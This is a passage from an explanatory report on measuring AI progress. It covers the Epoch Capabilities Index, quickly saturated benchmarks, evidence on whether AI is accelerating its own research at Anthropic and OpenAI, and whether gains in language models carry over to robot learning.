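The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, covers more than software and combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new ones score near 100 per cent on easy benchmarks. Epoch therefore estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as RoboColosseum does for robots. Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

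The index is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to the website Globaia. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, which is a rise of almost 16 points a year. The best score has therefore risen at nearly the same rate since 2024. The index is the best evidence that AI is improving at a fast but steady rate.

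The straight line partly depends on the scale. Naam reports that in METR's sample, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or eightfold growth, so a constant yearly gain on Epoch's scale would be exponential growth on METR's.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can settle whether AI is improving at a steady or increasing rate. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether a model improves as much between scores of 130 and 140 as it does between 150 and 160. The objection doesn't affect the ranking, so newer models are still better on these benchmarks. But a claim that the rate is steady or increasing only makes sense for a particular scale.

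The index also has smaller uncertainties. Epoch recalculates all of it whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. Its 90 per cent range for o1, a model from December 2024, is 140.9 to 143.7, so a one-point lead means little.

The index also doesn't show how close a model is to replacing a competent employee. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Hong tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two new models had the highest ECI scores at the time, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

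### Two benchmarks that filled up quickly

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematical problems. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Soon afterwards, the model solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

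The two percentages come from different sets of problems. Epoch's correction in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early models would have solved about 9 per cent of the valid problems instead of 5. The errors make the exact size of the rise uncertain, but they can't explain most of it.

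Errors like these can also hide progress. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main benchmarks for AI coding, measures how well models repair real software. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. Faulty tests lower models' scores and familiar problems raise them, so a change of a few points on such a benchmark is hard to interpret.

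Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster than those on FrontierMath. In this benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to work out the rules and goal of small game-like worlds without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.50 per cent at launch in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

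On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent using a different harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The ARC Prize Foundation uses its standard harness to compare models, so the fair comparison with March is 62.7 per cent. The 99.9 per cent score is the better measure of what the model can do with the best available software around it.

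The harness usually makes less difference to METR's results. When METR changed its evaluation software, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this is random variation, and on the larger set of tasks, each of the three models METR compared had almost the same time horizon with the old and new software.

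FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 show that AI systems reached a much higher level within months. They don't show that the rate increased, because a benchmark score can leap even when ability rises steadily. Suppose all the problems are about equally hard and a model's ability $\theta$ goes up by the same amount each year. The formula used for robots, $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, where $\beta$ is now the difficulty of the problems, then gives:

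| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% |

The score rises by 46 points between the second and third years and by only 22 in the years before and after. Somebody who looked only at years 1 to 3 would wrongly conclude that the model's improvement was accelerating sharply, and somebody who looked only at years 2 to 4 that it was slowing down.

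### Is the rate itself increasing?

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress. It found one in the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. METR's time horizon began growing about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. The evidence for an acceleration therefore comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

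The timing suggests that a new kind of model caused much of the change. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have gained only six. The rise has followed a straight line, so the rate seems to have increased once, around 2024, and settled at a higher value. A single increase would also explain why METR's doubling times get shorter for later starting dates, since the later periods contain less of the slow growth before 2024.

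The strongest evidence for a second acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the ECI and gave METR access to data on unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's broader estimate is that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

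Anthropic's progress may not represent the whole industry. Naam argues that much of its publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and the best ECI score across all companies has not accelerated in the same way. However, a public index can't include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

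Progress can also jump and then continue at a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a substantial jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If much of the gain came from the model's unusually large size, its developer can't count on the same boost every year. The chart has only a few models after the jump, so it is hard to distinguish the jump from a lasting increase in the rate.

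METR adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Researchers at both organisations are still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

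## Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't identify the cause. The cause could be more staff, more chips, or the models themselves, which now write code and run experiments for the people building their successors. If better AI does more of the research, the next model should arrive sooner and do even more of it. This feedback is a common reason for expecting AI to advance rapidly.

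In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" to design even better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this feedback can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automatic tests and chips, without any program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next. Greater use of AI in research doesn't prove that this is happening.

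### Better tools and harder problems

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the feedback would keep accelerating. Its central quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a new training method produces an equally good model with half as much computation.

The outcome depends on two numbers, which a simplified version of their model makes visible. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency leads to better AI, which multiplies the laboratory's research output by $r$. Good ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes $h$ times as much research as the last one. If the number of people and chips stays the same, the time $t$ for each doubling changes like this:

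$$t_{n+1} = \frac{h}{r}\,t_n.$$

Both cases below use invented numbers. The first doubling takes a year, and each further doubling takes 50 per cent more research than the one before ($h = 1.5$).

| Doubling of efficiency | Better AI adds 20% to research output ($r = 1.2$) | Better AI adds 80% ($r = 1.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 15 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 19 months | 8 months |
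| 4th | 23 months | 7 months |
| 5th | 29 months | 6 months |

With the weaker feedback, AI helps in every round but progress still slows, and the tenth doubling takes more than seven years. If $r$ and $h$ are equal, efficiency keeps doubling once a year. With the stronger feedback, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than six years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. A real laboratory would run into some limit first, and $r$ would fall or $h$ would rise.

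Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow automatically. A laboratory that has automated all its research will still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than its AI's ability to find them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* only if progress would speed up without growth in staff and chips. Leading AI companies have roughly doubled or tripled their staff every year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company with three times the resources may well progress faster without any help from its models.

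### What the companies measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have used their internal records to publish several figures on how much of this research AI now does.

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. The share was less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing the training. The share of code mostly concerns engineering, and it does not measure how much time Claude saved.

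In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

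To calculate the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore used Claude to rate Claude's own contribution.

Even with perfect grading, the jump from 1 to 26 per cent could exaggerate the change. If Claude gradually goes from needing ten instructions per task to needing two, a whole category of tasks may move from AL3 to AL4 within a month. The index also doesn't measure speed. A company could hand a quarter of its work to AI and still wait just as long for its experimental results.

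In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used agents was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

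OpenAI also counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. Three agents left running all day count as three workdays, whether or not they produce anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents still needed help with harder work, and somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

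An October report on work at Anthropic shows the same combination of heavy use and frequent supervision. By August, agents that take instructions from employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If those hours include the waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of actual work for every hour an employee worked.

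Outsiders can check very little of this. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Where the time goes

If one part of a job gets faster and the rest doesn't, the slow part soon takes up most of the time. Engineers know this as *Amdahl's law*. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes

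$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as fast. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project. With coding ten times as fast, the project goes 1.56 times as fast. With instant coding, it still goes only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before.

At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that checking it has become the bottleneck, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. The October report, which two Anthropic economists helped write, puts code changes per engineer at about five times the level of six months earlier. It adds that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*. One engineer interviewed for the report described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Setting up and supervising agents took up 22 per cent of interactive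 sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

Writing code is also only one step in AI research. Researchers have to design improvements, test them at scale, catch bugs during training and build the successful ideas into the main model. OpenAI points out that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

One of those steps is running experiments, which takes computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of its models and nearly all the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the laboratory may have enough chips to run only ten of them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025,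 but the company points out that it also had much more computing power by then.

An accidental test at OpenAI suggests how scarce chips are. In August, new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra and models of its class, and the computing power for their reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they used most of the freed chips for other models almost immediately, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

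More chips would help, but a laboratory can't build a data centre as quickly as an agent writes code. Local opposition also gets in the way. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data-centre projects in America were cancelled after protests.

When chips are scarce, somebody has to choose which experiments are worth running. OpenAI still leaves this choice to people, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what its agents write. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models do research on their own. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models were weak both at choosing good ideas and at carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to support a general conclusion, and newer models may do better.

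There is also some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project people have already planned is easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work.

### Picking the easy apples

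Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and its early pace is a poor guide to how long the rest of the tree will take.

METR tested whether AI can speed up AI development using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from an advanced version and could spend up to $10,000. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This result is better evidence about problems that people have already worked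 on extensively than about new ones, where more easy improvements may be left.

AI may also help with one part of training and not with another. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other part. Someone who measured progress during the spurt might mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

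Some improvements may help only in larger training runs. If so, a laboratory with new methods but no new chips would soon stop making progress. Research has found that past improvements produced bigger gains at large scale, but this may be because companies looked for methods that suited their growing supply of chips.

### Nine per cent when it takes fifteen

With the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They express ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and ask how much research effort each extra point adds. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

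$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{x}_{\text{research added per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points gained from efficiency}} > 1.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ that of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI agents. The team assumes that both triple every year, so the first term is 1. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and ECI scores, and implies that doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The condition holds if $x$ is more than about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make the laboratory's research about 15 per cent more productive.

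For the actual value, the team starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9 per cent per point. In the simplified model, this means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 48 per cent to research output, while the next doubling takes twice as much research. If Anthropic stopped adding people and chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

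The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and judged the results weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

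The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows run from about three to ten times a year. If the true figure is ten and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But effort may also be growing faster than the team assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models. The calculation helps show what researchers need to measure, but it is a weak basis for ruling out an acceleration.

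There is also a financial feedback, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for the chips and data used to improve the next models. With the 9 per cent figure, the research feedback comes to about 0.56, and the condition requires 1. The financial feedback could make up the difference, but it works more slowly because companies have to earn or borrow the money and build the data centres.

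### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast by October, which seems to contradict this, but it attributes only about 80 per cent of the increase to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, just short of doubling. METR's range for the total is 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below a doubling.

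After interviewing Anthropic's staff and seeing information about the company's training runs and computing power, METR concluded that growth in computing power does not explain the faster pace. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development at a leading company. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that independent contributions by AI could soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 2 is about what one would expect if experiments, review and judgement slow the rest of the work.

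A company can double its pace with the help of AI without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Even with the weaker feedback in the table, a sudden improvement in AI tools would speed up research for a while, until harder problems cancelled the gain. The acceleration could also stay limited to tasks where a program can check the result, such as improving code and algorithms, while AI improves much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

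A laboratory could measure the missing number directly by randomly giving some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improves the training methods with the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. They also want companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and agents, because there is almost no public data on the agents' share of that spending.

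## Will fast progress in software carry over to robots?

Some of the progress in language models already carries over to robots. Robot policies built on models trained on web data do much better than policies trained from scratch, and general-purpose models are getting better at planning chores and judging the results. People disagree mainly about whether progress will carry over to gripping, pushing and inserting objects, because the web contains little of what a robot needs to learn these skills.

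### The case for a shared path

Most VLAs start as vision-language models, which have already learned from text and images. Engineers then train them on robot movements. The model doesn't have to learn from the robot data what a cup looks like or what "next to the sink" means. When a better vision-language model comes out, engineers can build the next policy on it.

Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to repeat the history of language models. Until about 2023, developers mostly trained ever larger models to predict the next word in text from the web. They then selected better text and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. Vedder thinks robotics is still moving from raw data to selected data. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" because its researchers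 already know from language models that scale and quality matter, but have no free store of data like the web.

Vedder thinks reinforcement learning is the main unsolved problem, since people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task. His preferred solution is to copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, let the robot practise there and then return it to the real world.

He also says that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training, because its developers trained it on first-person videos of people and on recordings of remote-controlled robots. Astra got further than the specialised VLAs in RoboColosseum, which partly supports him. But if Vedder is right about the training data, some of Astra's lead comes from robot data rather than progress in language.

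Yuke Zhu, who leads a humanoid research team at Nvidia, also considers data the main bottleneck, according to a report on his talk at a robotics conference in June (陈, 2026, *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*). He wants to combine a large base of human video with synthetic data and a small amount of real robot data. In one of his examples, SONIC, a simulated humanoid learns to follow recorded human movements. Training took 9,000 hours of graphics-chip time and gave the robot the equivalent of thousands of years of practice. In another, EgoScale, less than 1 per cent of the data came from real robots. Zhu is optimistic, but he said nobody has found the final recipe yet.

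### Where the 100,000 years come from

Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect humanoids to work as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they underestimate how much data this will take. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares the data behind a large vision-language model with the robot data that researchers can collect in a year:

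$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of reading and viewing}}{1 \text{ year of robot data per calendar year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ calendar years}.$$

The upper figure is the time a person would need to read or view all the training data. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. Reading fifteen trillion tokens without a break would take about 90,000 years, at three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute. The lower figure comes from the largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of, which contained about one year of robot operation. Many people and robots had collected it in less than a year.

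The calculation assumes that researchers never collect data faster, that only robot data count, and that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model has hours of reading. Goldberg uses the calculation to show the size of the gap, then looks for ways to close it.

Data collection has already sped up. Physical Intelligence has tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, or more than two years of data. If researchers collected one year of data now and doubled the amount every year, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots running around the clock would take ten years. Paying human operators $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion in wages alone. Closing the gap therefore depends on money and fleet size as well as time.

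Nobody knows whether an hour of robot movement teaches a model more or less than an hour of reading, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Goldberg accepts that large models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the optimists about when.

### Moravec's paradox and a box of matches

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to match an adult on an intelligence test than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solves nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but fails at most household chores. The usual explanation for the paradox is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent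 and feels hard.

Moravec's paradox describes a pattern but doesn't prove that it will last. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. The company had trained the model further on these tasks, so the result shows that a robot can learn them, but not that it can do a new one without more training.

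In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, gives a more specific reason to expect slow progress. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to record and prepare the data. For example, speech systems use techniques from telephone engineering that preserve the parts of a sound that listeners need. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch.

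Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped a match and couldn't pick it up, and the task took her four times as long.

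Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoids on videos of people, were collecting the wrong data. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do Goldberg and Zhu.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws from it. The woman still lit the match, so a skilled brain can partly make up for numb fingertips. But she could feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had learned the skill with a full sense of touch. A robot trained only on video has none of these advantages.

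### Can human video replace robot data?

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doubts that computers will soon be able to recover exact finger movements from it. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Newer projects make the problem easier by using first-person video in which software tracks the hands.

*HumanScale* (2026) compared such videos with real robot data as preparation for the same kind of robot training. For equal numbers of hours, the human videos could give better results. As the researchers increased the amount of human video from 100 to 5,000 hours, the error in predicting robot movements fell roughly according to

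$$L = a - b\ln D,$$

where $L$ is the error, $D$ is the number of hours, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. *EgoScale* (2026), the project Zhu described, also found steady improvement as it added human video, up to 20,000 hours according to Zhu.

The formula implies that more video helps, but that each equal improvement takes many times more of it. The increase from 100 to 5,000 hours is a factor of 50, so getting the same improvement again would take 250,000 hours, and a third time 12.5 million. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that a system called Dyna-2 has already used a million hours, or about 114 years of video, so researchers can still get some further improvement by adding more.

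A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will get a cup to the sink. *Open-HumanWAM* therefore tested whether complete policies succeeded, and found that both the variety and the length of the videos mattered. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences between human and robot movement can limit what a robot learns from a video even when the hand tracking is accurate.

A controlled comparison suggests that human video works best in combination with robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) first trained VLAs on robot datasets of different variety, then trained them further with or without human data. In tests on situations that appeared only in the human data, that data helped only if the earlier robot data were varied enough. *HumanScale* used human video at an earlier stage of training, which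 may explain its more favourable result, but it also needed robot data afterwards.

Simulation can supply much of the data robots need to learn to walk, but errors in simulated contact are still a problem for learning to handle objects. Zhu's team is trying to avoid this problem with DreamZero, which turns a video-generating model into one that controls a robot. Chen said in a talk that AI-generated movements were worth almost as much for training as real ones. The published version of the talk doesn't describe the experiment behind this claim, so it is weak evidence for now.

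The decisive test would be to add much more human video while keeping the amount of robot data fixed. If robots then got steadily better at plugging in chargers or buttoning shirts in unfamiliar homes, optimists such as Zhu would have the better case. If prediction error kept falling but robots stopped improving at these tasks, a likely reason would be that video lacks information about touch and force.

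### Can working robots pay for their own data?

Goldberg proposes that robots collect data while they do useful work. Because general-purpose robots don't exist yet, he wants companies to begin with narrow jobs and to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as calculated motion planning, so that the robots are reliable enough to sell. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the summary of a talk, he argues that industry will adopt robots that bring a return on investment. Their data should then improve the robots and help them learn related skills, a cycle Goldberg calls a "data flywheel".

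His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data, or about one package every seven seconds of machine time. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Ambi has used the data to develop a machine that stacks packages, which is a very different task from sorting them.

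At Ambi's average pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. A fleet 1,800 times as large could collect it in ten years, but most of the data would still show packages. The flywheel therefore depends on whether experience from one job reduces the work of teaching the next. Goldberg doesn't report a comparison of stacking robots trained with and without the sorting data, which would measure this directly.

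There is better evidence that robots can improve at a job they already do, as they did in the experiment with up to 96 robots. But people had to stay with those robots to reset and label every attempt, so the experiment doesn't show that such practice is worth the human labor it requires. Physical Intelligence said in February 2026 that its partners were already using its models to solve real problems, and their work may eventually provide better evidence.

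A useful measure over the next few years will be how many new demonstrations a commercial fleet needs for its second, fifth and tenth job. A steep fall in that number, with customers paying the full cost of the robots, would be evidence of rapid progress. If each job needs about as many demonstrations as the last, the fleets may be good businesses without bringing general-purpose robots much closer.

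### Does a better model make a better robot?

Researchers can test how much progress in AI models carries over to robots by replacing the vision-language model in a robot policy and keeping everything else the same. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models this way. Each model received a camera image and an instruction, and a small additional network, which added less than 1 per cent to the number of weights, turned its output into movements. All the policies had the same robot training and were tested only in simulation.

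| Model inside the policy | Weights | Calvin: tasks completed out of five | SimplerEnv: success | LIBERO-Long: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
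| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

The largest Qwen3-VL model has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest, but it was no better on Calvin and worse on LIBERO-Long. Some of the researchers work on Qwen at Alibaba, so they had little reason to hope for this result. The SimplerEnv scores come from 96 trials per model, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Across all nine models, those with better scores on general question-answering tests tended to do better on Calvin, but not on the other two benchmarks.

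Pretraining on text and images still mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models for robot control from random weights instead of pretrained ones, its score on the Calvin benchmark fell from 4.06 to 1.77. A robot policy therefore needs this pretraining, but a generally better model won't necessarily make a better policy.

The part that processes images seems to be the main weakness. When the team kept it fixed during robot training, the same model's Calvin score fell to 2.82. None of the models given extra training on questions about distances, positions or robot actions did better overall than the original.

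In a further experiment, the team first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict real robot actions, then kept its image-processing part fixed while training the policy. The success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6 to 45.7 per cent when the earlier training had updated the image-processing part, but was 28.0 per cent when it had updated only the language part. This suggests that a model good at describing a scene may still miss visual details that a robot needs to move, and that robot data can supply them.

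Other studies have found more carry-over. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports that more capable models generally produced better robot policies, and suggests that its larger action network could make better use of these models than the small one in Zhang's experiment. *VLA Foundry* (2026) also reports better results with a stronger vision-language model. Its policy beat the team's earlier one by more than 20 percentage points, though the vision-language model was not the only difference between the two.

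*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) changed only the weights of the vision-language model, and additional training designed for robots brought gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points. The resulting policy still succeeded in only 7.6 per cent of attempts on the difficult RoboDojo benchmark.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three vision-language models on real robots. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt, and larger models weren't consistently better. Better vision-language models can therefore help robots, but developers can't count on a fixed improvement from each new model.

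### Does reasoning help with contact and force?

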